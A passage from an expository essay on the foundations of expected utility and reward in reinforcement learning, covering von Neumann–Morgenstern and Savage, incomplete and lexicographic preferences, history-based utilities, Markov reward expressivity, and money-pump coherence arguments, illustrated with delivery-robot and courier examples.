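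Only one p can fit, because a larger chance of b is always better. If one lottery gives a 0.7 chance of b and another gives a 0.6 chance, with w otherwise, we can arrange them so that both give b in 60% of cases and w in 30%. In the remaining 10%, the first gives b and the second gives w. By independence, the agent should ignore the cases where they match, so it prefers the first lottery.

Now take any lottery that gives outcomes o₁, o₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …. By independence, replacing each outcome with its equivalent lottery between b and w doesn't make the whole better or worse. After the replacement, the only possible prizes are b and w, and the total chance of b is

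p₁ · u(o₁) + p₂ · u(o₂) + …

This is the expected utility of the original lottery. Since the agent prefers larger chances of b, it ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

On this scale, the original robot's utilities are 0.8 for going direct, 0.2 for turning back, 0.6 for the ferry and 0.1 for a bad crossing. The highway's expected utility is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the robot finds it as good as a 68% chance of the best final state. The expected utility is 0.6 for the ferry and 0.55 for the bridge.

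### What the scale fixes

We could replace 0 and 1 with any two numbers, as long as the best outcome gets the higher one and the worst gets the lower. Those two numbers would then determine the utilities of all the other outcomes. The utility function is therefore *unique up to a positive affine transformation*. This means that if u represents the agent's preferences by expected utility, the other functions that do so are exactly those of the form a·u + c, with a positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in this way.

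Multiplying all the robot's utilities by 5 and subtracting 100 changes none of its choices, but cubing them can. Multiplying by any positive number and adding any constant also preserves the ratios between gaps, so the gap between the outcomes at 8 and 10 remains half the gap between those at 4 and 8. But it is meaningless to call the ferry, at 8, twice as good as turning back, at 4, because adding 10 to every utility makes them 18 and 14. A negative utility also doesn't mean that an outcome is bad in itself.

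The scale also can't be used to compare two agents. Steele and Stefánsson imagine two people who rank three holidays in the same way and accept the same odds between them. One may find the best holiday wonderful, while the other finds it only the least bad of the three. If two robots compete for the last place on the ferry, we could add up their utilities for each outcome and choose the higher total. But multiplying one robot's utilities by a thousand may well change which robot gets the place, even though it changes none of that robot's choices. We could put everybody on a scale from 0 to 1, but the four axioms don't support that further assumption.

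Even within one agent, the numbers mix how much the agent values each outcome with how it feels about risk. In Poole and Mackworth's example, someone would pay $1,000 to remove a 0.03% chance of losing a million dollars, although the average loss is only $300. Extra money may matter less to this person the more they have, or they may dislike risk itself. Steele and Stefánsson note that the standard theories don't separate these attitudes, and some critics object to that. The −1/u robot's choices likewise don't show whether it cares little about improving outcomes that are already good or dislikes gambling.

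### Deriving the probabilities as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given. The robot's 0.8 probability of a clear highway came from its own world model. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences. Ramsey had sketched a similar result in 1926 without a full proof.

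Savage's agent ranks acts, and an act assigns an outcome to every way the world might be. We can find out how likely the robot thinks a clear highway is by letting it choose between two bets. It wins a prize in the first if the highway is clear, and the same prize in the second if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 numbered balls has a number from 1 to n. If it is indifferent at n = 80, its probability is 0.8. This works only if the choice doesn't depend on what the prize is, which is one of Savage's axioms. Another axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, corresponds to independence and requires the agent to ignore the cases in which two acts have the same outcome when comparing them. If an agent's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, they are represented by a unique probability function together with a utility function that is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

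The result also depends on the assumption that an outcome is equally good in every state of the world. Without it, we could describe the original robot as giving a clear highway a probability of only 0.5, if we also multiplied its utilities by 1.6 when the highway is clear and by 0.4 when it is jammed. Each state's contribution to expected utility would stay the same, since 0.5 × 16 equals 0.8 × 10, so the robot's choices alone couldn't rule out this description.

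To make the assumption plausible, we have to describe the outcomes in more detail. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that nobody could ever choose, which yields "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts by ranking propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the ferry". But in his theory, the same preferences may fit two probability functions that differ on which of two events is more likely. The theory also needs a technical axiom, which Jeffrey wrote is there "because we need it".

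### Are transitivity and independence demands of reason?

The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent with cyclic preferences would pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. The philosopher John Broome argues instead that transitivity is part of what "better" means. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate Larry Temkin's doubts about transitivity with three cars. When someone compares A with B, speed matters most, and B is no worse than A. When they compare B with C, safety matters most, and C is no worse than B. But when they compare A with C, beauty matters most, and A may be better. Broome would reply that how good a car is can't depend on which car it is compared with, unless the comparison changes something that belongs in the description of the outcome. A planning agent has a more practical reason to have transitive preferences. If it strictly prefers A to B, B to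 C and C to A, none of the three is best, so it has no value for that choice to use when evaluating earlier ones.

Independence is the most important of the theorem's four axioms. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, find that preferences that satisfy independence have a form of expected utility representation even without the other three, as long as every lottery is at least as good as itself. Bowling and colleagues explain the appeal of independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads and the other gives a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, however likely tails is.

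The objection is that outcomes that can't occur together may still affect each other's value. Winning nothing may be worse for someone who turned down a certain prize, and the economist Maurice Allais based a pair of choices on this. The earlier robot that scored plans by their average minus three standard deviations also violates independence. It prefers the direct route to the detour when the road is certain to be clear, but it prefers the detour when each option is mixed with the same chance of a jam. This is why backward induction failed to find the plan that the robot scored highest at the start. That failure is a strong practical reason for independence, but it doesn't show that people who care about the spread of results are making a mistake.

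### Several utility functions instead of one

Poole and Mackworth defend completeness by arguing that an agent has to act, and that by acting it at least implicitly prefers one outcome to another. This is convincing if "prefers" just means "chooses". But the man who always took the top file from a stack made choices without having any view about the candidates. If preferences are judgements, an agent may have no judgement about how two outcomes compare. Steele and Stefánsson, for example, doubt that everyone must be able to rank two more literate people in the world against two more people who reach the age of sixty.

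Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If the robot were indifferent between the ferry and the highway, the slightest improvement to the ferry would make it choose the ferry. If it can't compare them, a slightly better ferry may leave it as undecided as before.

The mathematician Robert Aumann considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's without it. One of its theorems was false as stated, and Aumann's correction (1964) added the conditions under which it holds. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) shows that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that satisfy the other axioms, with continuity in a slightly stronger form.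 The agent considers A at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility. If some functions rank A higher and others rank B higher, the agent has no preference between them.

Suppose one robot's set contains only u and −1/u. Both functions rank the bridge below the ferry, so the robot rejects the bridge. The highway is best by u and the ferry is best by −1/u, so both plans remain. They are *undominated*, meaning no other available plan is at least as good by every function and better by at least one. If we add u³ to the set, the bridge becomes undominated too, and the robot can't reject any of the three plans.

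The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a different rule, under which an agent may choose an option only if it is best by at least one of the agent's functions. The two rules can give different results. If the set contains only −1/u and u³, the highway comes second by both, so Levi's rule excludes it even though no other plan dominates it. This difference disappears once the set also contains every weighted average of its functions. If we put −1/u and u³ on a scale from 0 to 1 and average them equally, the highway scores 0.68 and the bridge and ferry each score 0.60, so the highway is best by one of the functions in the set.

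An agent left with several actions may use another rule to choose among them. It could cautiously take the action whose lowest expected utility across the utility functions is highest. But this means comparing numbers from different utility functions, which is as arbitrary as comparing two agents' utilities. If −1/u and u³ are both scaled to run from 0 to 1, the agent takes the bridge. Adding 1 to every value of the second function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but the agent then takes the ferry.

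Many philosophers accept incomplete preferences as rational. Following Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that the gaps could be filled without violating the other axioms. This seems a better requirement than completeness, because having to choose an option is no reason to think it better than the others.

### Values that outrank others at any odds

Suppose the robot's first priority is that nobody gets hurt, and it considers the parcel only when two actions are equally safe. Take three outcomes: the parcel arrives on time, it arrives late, or someone gets hurt. The robot prefers a late parcel to a lottery between a parcel on time and an injury if the lottery has any chance of injury, and prefers the lottery if that chance is zero. It is not indifferent at any probability, so its preferences violate continuity. Calibration would have to give a late parcel the same utility as a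 parcel on time, although the robot prefers the parcel on time.

There are only three outcomes here, so assigning them numbers is easy. But the robot ranks lotteries over these outcomes first by the chance of injury and then by the chance of a parcel on time, and these probabilities vary continuously. Debreu showed that this kind of ranking has no real-valued utility function.

Such an agent needs a list of utilities instead of a single number. It compares actions by the expected value of the first utility and uses the second only to break ties. Nakamura credits Hausner (1954) with the first theory of this kind, and *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation of the lists. A single utility with infinite values can't replace the list. If an injury had a utility of minus infinity, every action with any chance of injury would have the same expected utility, and the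 robot couldn't choose the safer of two slightly dangerous roads.

Many people feel that $10 isn't worth any risk of death, however small. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. This shows that few of us refuse every risk of death when offered a small sum, but not that it is always irrational to refuse.

Some philosophers have recently defended lexicographic utilities, with catastrophes ranked first, as a way to make the precautionary principle exact. But nearly every action slightly changes the chance of a catastrophe, so the robot would hardly ever use its second utility. It would take the side road for a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of injury, whatever happened to the parcel. Stefánsson raised this kind of objection in 2024, arguing that agents with lexicographic utilities are far too sensitive to trivial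 differences in the first value. Daniel Steel, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches published a reply in 2025.

In a finite tree, a designer can get the same choices from an ordinary utility function with a large enough penalty for injury. If the parcel's utilities span 10 points and the chances of injury under any two plans are either equal or at least one in a million apart, a penalty of more than 10 million points is enough. In another tree, where the chances differ by one in a billion, a better result for the parcel could outweigh a higher chance of injury under the same penalty.

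## Should the score go to the final state or to the whole history?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any set of outcomes, so whoever designs the agent still has to decide what an outcome is. The utility function can score only the final state, it can score each step and add the scores up, or it can score the entire history at once. Write t for one step, meaning a state, the action the agent takes there and the state that follows. The three options are then

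final state: u(s_T)

sum over steps: r(t₁) + r(t₂) + … + r(t_T)

whole history: u(t₁, t₂, …, t_T)

The score of a single step, r(t), is a *reward*.

For the delivery robot at the river, the choice makes no difference, because only one path leads to each final state. All three options can also represent a toll of 1 point for entering the highway. The designer can make it a negative reward on the first step, or count the money spent as part of each final state and lower the four highway utilities by 1. Either way, the highway is then worth 7.8 and the side road 8, so the robot takes the side road.

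In many tasks, different paths lead to the same end. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) contrast chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, where only the result matters, with gymnastics and diving, where it matters how the athlete performs.

Scoring the final state is a special case of adding up rewards. If each state s has a number φ(s), and the reward for a step is the change in that number, then the intermediate numbers cancel and the rewards add up to φ(final state) − φ(first state). Adding up rewards is itself a special case of scoring whole histories.

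### The courier and the parcel

A courier starts from a square with roads to a depot, a café, a client and his home. His job is to collect a parcel from the depot and take it to the client, and his day ends when he reaches the client or goes home. Delivering the parcel is worth 10. Arriving without it is worth 0, because the client then cancels the order. Going home is worth 4, because he can still deliver tomorrow.

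He could go to either the depot or the café, then back to the square and on to the client. Both routes end at the client's door, but one is worth 10 and the other 0, so no function of his final location can score both correctly.

Adding up rewards for the courier's movements doesn't work either. Going straight to the client is worth 0 and going straight home is worth 4, so those trips must have rewards of 0 and 4. A round trip to the depot followed by a visit to the client is worth 10, so the round trip must have a reward of 10. But the same round trip followed by going home is worth only 4, so its reward must also be 0. If the designer chooses 10, the courier scores 14 for collecting the parcel and taking it home, but only 10 for delivering it.

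Adding one bit to the state to record whether the courier has the parcel solves the problem. The designer can then assign utility 10 to being at the client with the parcel, 0 to being at the client without it, and 4 to being at home. The designer can also use rewards, with 10 for arriving at the client with the parcel, 4 for going home, and 0 for everything else.

The missing bit, whether the parcel was in the van, was already a fact about the world, so a world model that tracked the van's contents would have needed no repair. Other events leave no trace, so if it mattered whether the courier had gone past the café, he would have to remember it or write it down.

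### Enlarging the state, and what it costs

Any utility function over histories can be written as a function of the final state if the state records enough of the past. In the extreme case, each state is the complete history so far, so the final state is the whole history.

The agent can usually remember much less than the whole history. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and the agent would rank all possible continuations the same way after either one. When the courier is in the square, this leaves two states, one for histories that include the depot and one for histories that don't. Other goals need more memory. If the courier had to visit the depot and the client equally often, he would have to track the difference between the two visit counts, and if his work never ended, the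 number of states would be unlimited.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define utility on histories of states. For tasks that consist of separate episodes, they split the state into two parts. In their example of a machine that sorts mail, the letter feeder is the "configuration" part, which determines what happens next. The bins are the "value" part, which records where each letter went and so determines the utility.

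Backward induction also works directly on histories. The value of a complete history is its utility, and the value of an unfinished history h is

V(h) = max_a Σ_o P(o | h, a) · V(h followed by a and o)

where o is what the agent observes after action a. The difficulty is the number of histories. If the utility depends on the whole history, two branches that meet in the same state may still deserve different scores, so they can no longer share a value. With three actions and two possible observations, each step multiplies the number of histories by six. After ten steps there are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 of them. With 100 states and a utility that depends only on the final state or on added rewards, the agent needs just 1,000 values, one for each state at each step.

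Remembering one bit doubles this to 2,000. Ten independent bits raise it to 1,024,000, and sixteen raise it to 65,536,000, which is more than the number of histories. Enlarging the state therefore saves work only if a short record of the past is enough to compute the score.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which preferences over full histories have a recursive form, even if the agent's attitudes to time and risk depend on its past. One condition is that the agent always agrees with its future self once the next state is known. The paper then uses the recursion to reduce histories to states.

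### A reward from four axioms

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, the *reward hypothesis* is Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number received at each step. Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the claim to hold.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to lotteries over histories, already give a reward. They guarantee a utility u(h) for every history h, finished or not. The reward for taking step t after history h can then be the amount of utility that the step adds:

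r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history minus the utility of the empty one. Suppose the courier's unfinished day has utility 4, the same as going home. Then arriving at the client with the parcel gives a reward of 6, arriving without it gives −4, and going home gives 0.

Bowling and colleagues say that the reward hypothesis holds trivially in this sense. But the reward for the same step can differ from one history to another, so calculating it may require remembering the entire past. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, and the four axioms are not enough to guarantee a reward of this kind.

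### The fifth axiom

The additional axiom is *temporal γ-indifference*. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B over histories, the agent is indifferent between these two gambles:

- "t, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- "t, then B" with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

In other words, putting t in front of any two histories multiplies the gap between their utilities by γ(t). The axiom uses gambles because the agent's preferences are over lotteries, and the agent has no utilities until the theorem establishes them.

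Suppose A has utility 10 and B has utility 4, and t adds 2 points but halves the value of everything after it. Then "t, then A" has utility 7 and "t, then B" has utility 4, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 3. With γ(t) = 0.5, the probabilities in the gambles are 2/3 and 1/3. The first gamble is worth 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 4 = 6, and the second is worth 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 10 = 6.

Suppose γ(t) is 1 and a fair coin decides whether the agent gets A or B. If one of the two has to begin with the extra step t, the axiom requires that the agent not care which one, even if it much prefers A to B.

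Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they have a utility function of the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

with u = 0 for the empty history. Here the step comes before the history, whereas in the earlier formula it came after. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

u(t₁, t₂, t₃, …) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁) · r(t₂) + γ(t₁) · γ(t₂) · r(t₃) + …

To prove this from the axioms, first choose a utility function that gives the empty history 0, and define r(t) as the utility of step t by itself. Now apply the fifth axiom with a history h as A and the empty history as B. The two gambles have equal expected utility, and multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

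u(t followed by h) + γ(t) · 0 = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

which is the formula. In the other direction, if the formula holds, then u(t followed by A) − γ(t) · u(A) equals r(t), and so does the same expression with B in place of A. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives back the axiom.

If γ(t) is 1 at every step, the agent adds up its rewards. If γ(t) is a constant below 1, it is the usual *discount factor*, and later rewards count for less. If γ(t) is 0 at some step, nothing after that step counts, as at the end of a game. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a chance of stopping can replace a constant discount factor. For example, a factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a one-in-ten chance that the activity ends after each step.

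The agent's preferences determine both numbers, up to the scale of the rewards. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds them by comparing lotteries over single steps and over the same step taken twice. For example, if a step has utility 2 and taking it twice has utility 3, then 3 = 2 + γ(t) × 2, so γ(t) is 0.5.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier added a series of stronger and stronger conditions to the four axioms:

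| Added condition | What it requires | Utility of t followed by h |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing more | Any number |
| Memorylessness | The past doesn't change the ranking of continuations | r(t) + m(t) · u(h), with m(t) positive |
| Additivity | The past doesn't change the gaps between them either | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

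Memorylessness allows a history made of two better halves to score lower than one made of two worse halves. Suppose a worker can spend the morning on a tiring job that earns 2 points but cuts the value of the afternoon to a tenth, or on an easy job that earns 1 point and has no such effect. The afternoon's work is worth either 10 or 5 points before any reduction. The tiring job and the better afternoon each score higher alone, but together they score 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while the easy job and the worse afternoon score 1 + 5 = 6. Additivity rules this out because, under it, replacing both halves with better ones always raises the total score.

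All these results are about preferences over histories, and a further assumption is needed to turn them into preferences over policies. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step on, the agent always finds the first policy's histories at least as good as the second's. They present this as one simple way to treat activities without a fixed end. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) classes this assumption as a "semantic" axiom and leaves a full study of the alternatives to future work.

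### Reasonable goals that break the axioms

The courier's goal breaks the fifth axiom. Without the parcel, going home scores 4 points more than visiting the client. After a trip to the depot, visiting the client scores 6 points more than going home. No factor between 0 and 1 can turn a gap of −4 into a gap of 6.

The same thing happens whenever an earlier event changes which later event is better. Someone may want to apologise only after doing something wrong, or to visit a different museum each day. These goals aren't irrational, so the fifth axiom is a condition on how the designer has described the steps, not a requirement of reason as transitivity may be. The courier's preferences satisfy it once "arriving with the parcel" and "arriving without it" are different steps.

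Enlarging the state doesn't always help. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent scored on its average total minus a penalty for variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to add 0 or 1. If it always adds 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it adds the opposite of what it received, the total is always 1. The second plan is better when the penalty is more than 2 points per unit of variance, but the agent has to remember the first number to carry it out.

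They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest a larger state. The larger state fixes the choice in their example, because a reward for picking the opposite number makes the right plan optimal. But a penalty for variance violates independence, as the earlier robot's penalty for standard deviation did, and recording the past in the state can't change that. The larger state therefore reproduces the best plan but doesn't represent all the agent's preferences.

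Goals with a limit on an average violate independence too. Suppose a robot wants the highest average score it can get while using at most 6 litres of fuel on average. One plan scores 4 and uses 5 litres, and another scores 10 and uses 7, so the robot prefers the first. Mixing each plan with an even chance of staying in the garage, which scores 0 and uses no fuel, brings both below the limit. The robot then prefers the mixture with the second plan, which scores 5 on average, compared with 2 for the other. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can also violate continuity.

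They find it hard to accept that the best thing to do after one history could depend on other histories that might have happened but didn't. Here the robot can burn 7 litres on the road only because it might have stayed in the garage. But a company that must keep its fleet's average fuel use below a legal limit has exactly this kind of goal.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define tasks in terms of behaviour. Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent, and tries to convey it by choosing a Markov reward. Her task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length. Abel and colleagues find tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can convey.

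In one example, Bob walks on a grid and should always move in the same direction, whichever one he picks. The state is his position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why no Markov reward can express this task. A Markov reward makes certain actions optimal in each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks one of them. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then both moves are optimal on every square, so a zigzag that mixes them is optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

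The remedy for the courier's errand also works for the walk. If the state includes Bob's first direction, each square becomes five states, one for a walk that hasn't started and one for each of the four directions. The reward can then be higher for moves that repeat the first one.

Alice can also sometimes succeed by weakening her requirement. Suppose Bob passes through two states and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. Alice accepts every policy except taking action 2 both times. If the three acceptable policies must all be optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state, so the forbidden policy is optimal too. But if the acceptable policies only have to be better than the forbidden one, she can subtract a point for each use of action 2. The acceptable policies then score 0, −1 and −1, and the forbidden one scores −2.

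Another of their examples is less convincing as a limit on rewards. In it, Alice accepts one policy but rejects another that differs only in a state Bob never reaches, as the river robot's two highway policies differ only at the fork. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce identical histories, so a goal about histories gives no reason to prefer either. Anyone who prefers one wants something other than a good result.

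Abel and colleagues also give Alice an efficient way to test whether rewards can express her task when the world has finitely many states. Each policy's value is a sum of the unknown rewards, weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to each state, so her requirements become linear equations and inequalities. For a set of acceptable policies, she only needs to compare them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single action. Linear programming, a standard method, then either finds suitable rewards or shows that there are none.

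They ran this test on random sets of policies, 200 for each setting, usually in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, and more of them were when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. People don't choose goals at random, so we can infer little from this about how often a designer would meet the problem. A more important result in practice is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two worlds but no single reward that works in both, so Alice has to know which world Bob will be in.

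### When only the best plan gets the right score

Conveying one best policy is much easier than conveying a whole ranking. If a designer wants a particular action in each state, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a reward of 1 for that action and −1 for any other is enough. (Utilities over whole histories are so flexible that critics say they fit any behaviour, a charge for the next section.)

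Pitis illustrates the difference with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. Staying on the high, middle or low path has a utility of 50, 0 or 100, respectively. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that include jumps, and shows that no reward with a fixed discount factor fits them all if the only states are the three paths. With a factor of 0.9, rewards that match the agent's best routes give the middle path a higher value than the high path, although the agent prefers the high path.

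Pitis argues that these preferences are not irrational. From the four axioms and three more about planning over time, he derives the same kind of formula as the others, with a reward and a discount factor that both depend on the state and action. The discount factor can exceed 1 for some steps, as long as the distant future still counts for less. Some economists had ruled this out because repeating such a step forever would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that the agent needn't have preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which White plays the same pawn move every turn.

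He also proves that for any fixed discount factor γ below 1, some reward gives the best policy its correct value in every state, though it may give other policies the wrong values. For each action, this reward is the value of taking the action and then acting as well as possible, minus γ times the expected value of the next state.

If γ = 0 for the river robot, the reward for each action is just the value of taking it and then acting as well as possible. The highway gets 8.8 and the side road 8, so the robot makes the right first choice, and it also chooses correctly at each later point. But because γ is 0, only the first reward counts when we compare whole plans. A plan that takes the highway, makes the detour when the road is clear and waits when it is jammed scores 8.8, although it is worth only 6. It therefore ranks above taking the side road and the ferry, which is worth 8. This doesn't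 matter for a robot that always finds the best plan, but it could badly mislead one that can't.

### Money won in stages

Adding up the values of a single-decision utility function over several decisions can also be a mistake. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (Megiddo, 2023) considers a choice between a certain $400 and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. A cautious person might take the $400. If we add up that person's utilities over 100 such choices, the expected sum is highest when they take the $400 every time, which earns them $40,000. Gambling every time gives $50,000 on average, and more than $40,000 about 97% of the time.

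If utility depends on the total, the second payment adds u(r₁ + r₂) − u(r₁) rather than u(r₂). Megiddo gives an example with two rounds and a logarithmic utility, u(x) = ln(1 + x). After the person wins $400, a certain $400 adds 0.692 to utility and the gamble adds about 0.626 on average, so the person takes the $400. After the person wins $1,000, the certain $400 adds 0.336 and the gamble about 0.347, so the person gambles. The best plan is to take the $400 both times, which has a utility of 6.686, compared with an expected utility of 6.624 for gambling first.

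He concludes that utility can't be additive unless it is proportional to money. This is right about utilities that come from a single bet on money, but it doesn't apply to agents whose preferences satisfy the fifth axiom with γ(t) = 1. Their utility is a sum of rewards by construction, and the rewards needn't be amounts of money.

Megiddo also claims that winnings change the odds a person will accept whenever each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. The exponential utility function u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/500) is a counterexample. For two payments x and y,

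u(x + y) = u(x) + e^(−x/500) · u(y)

This is the formula from the theorem, with a discount factor that depends on the latest payment. Earlier winnings shrink the value of everything that follows by the same factor, so they never change the best choice and can be forgotten. A person with this utility function takes the certain $400 in every round, even if there are 100 rounds.

A person with logarithmic utility has to remember their total winnings, but not how they won them. Each round pays $0, $400 or $1,000, so ten rounds have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible payment histories but at most 66 different totals. Megiddo finds the best plan by backward induction, using the total so far as the state.

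## Does the rule exclude any behaviour?

The usual way to show that the rule excludes some behaviour is a *money pump*, a series of trades that costs an agent money and gives it nothing in return. Yudkowsky describes one in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A customer prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both at no charge, and he accepts each time. He now has the slice he started with and one penny less. If each preference is worth a penny to him, the seller can charge for all three swaps and repeat the cycle.

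His strategy is *dominated*, because another available strategy does strictly better. He could have refused every swap and kept his penny. Following any consistent ranking of the toppings would have prevented this loss. There are six such rankings without ties, and the argument gives no reason to favour one over another.

The same thing can happen with exchange rates. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, however much she values oranges.

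In a third case, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. He must then behave as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he would never think of doing so. Suppose he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, but refuses to spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that would save three people. By buying the machine instead, he could save two more lives and have $900,000 left. (Yudkowsky adds that this works exactly only if each option is small compared with the budget.)

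Inconsistent probabilities can also lose someone money. Someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and 70 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. The two tickets cost $1.30 and together pay exactly $1 however the coin lands.

All these arguments assume something about what the agent wants. Alice has lost something only if she wants apples, and the administrator has made a mistake only if he wants to save lives. Yudkowsky acknowledges this assumption, but it limits what the arguments can prove.

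### A utility function for anything

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021) notes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that others had made the same observation before Shah. One such function gives utility 1 to every history in which the agent always does what it actually would do given the entire past, and 0 to all other histories. The agent then gets 1 however chance turns out, so its expected utility is 1, and no policy can score higher.

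In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, discusses a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller makes three choices, and each time can stay where he is or go to either of the other cities, there are 3³ = 27 possible histories. A utility function can assign 1 to the round trip and 0 to the other 26.

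Backward induction on histories confirms this. Once he has reached Berkeley by way of San Jose, going to San Francisco is worth 1 and his other two options are worth 0. Going to Berkeley is therefore worth 1 when he is in San Jose, and going to San Jose is worth 1 at the start, while the other options at both steps are worth 0. He maximises expected utility at every step, even though he spends $150 to end up where he began.

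Grace points out that someone who pays to go to Paris and back may just have wanted to be in Paris for a while. The traveller may likewise have wanted the trip, but this explanation predicts more than the function above. If he values the three-leg round trip at $200, he should still go when each leg costs $60 and stay at home when each costs $70. The function with a single 1 implies nothing about other fares until somebody adds what he would do at them, and it takes 27 numbers to describe three moves.

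Other assumptions about an agent can also make any behaviour fit the rule. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes maximises utility whatever it does. Unusual beliefs can also explain a choice. The river robot, with its usual utilities, would take the side road if it thought the chance of a clear highway was below two thirds. An observer who sees it take the side road therefore can't conclude that it has broken the rule.

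### Fixing the outcomes first

The construction depends on the observer being free to decide what counts as an outcome. Suppose the observer decides in advance that only the traveller's final city and remaining money count, and that more money is better. The round trip leaves the traveller in San Francisco with $150 less than if he had stayed there. No utility function that meets these conditions makes the round trip the best choice.

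A small theorem does the same without mentioning money. Take a world without chance, in which the agent always knows the state, and score only the final state. Suppose that from one position the agent could end in either x or y, and it ends in x. From another position it could also end in either, and it ends in y. If its policy is optimal from both positions, then

u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(x)

so x and y have the same utility. If such pairs link all the final states, the only utility function that fits gives every final state the same value.

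A traveller always moves on to the next city in a loop. With one move left, he goes from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley, and from Berkeley to San Francisco, although he could always stay where he is or go to either of the other two cities. His choices fit a utility function over final cities only if he doesn't care which city he ends up in. If he also wants to keep his money, he should stay put.

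The theorem depends on the agent being able to reach the same final state from different positions. In the river robot's tree, only one path leads to each final state, so any policy maximises some utility function over final states. For example, a robot that chooses the highway, then makes the detour when the road is clear and waits when it is jammed, maximises the function that gives 1 to those two final states and 0 to the others. Allowing rewards before the final state also makes any policy optimal for some reward function, because an observer can assign a large enough reward to each step the agent takes.

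Ngo doubts that outcomes should be momentary states. A writer may want their book to be read in each of the next thousand years. This goal is about the whole history of the world, and there may be no moment at which the state of the world shows whether it was achieved, because records can disappear or be false.

The traveller also doesn't return to exactly the same state, because he is older and remembers the journey. If San Francisco before the trip and San Francisco after it are different outcomes, his preferences needn't be cyclic. People usually ignore such details. We think someone inconsistent if they refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, even though they now remember refusing it. But no theorem requires an agent to ignore these details. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, doesn't specify which states count as different outcomes.

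Ngo therefore suggests no longer using formal coherence to predict real behaviour. He would rather ask whether an agent is "goal-directed", Shah's term, which openly relies on judgement. In a later note he says he is no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence, one for states and one for histories, are useful, though he stands by the broad argument.

### Which differences should count?

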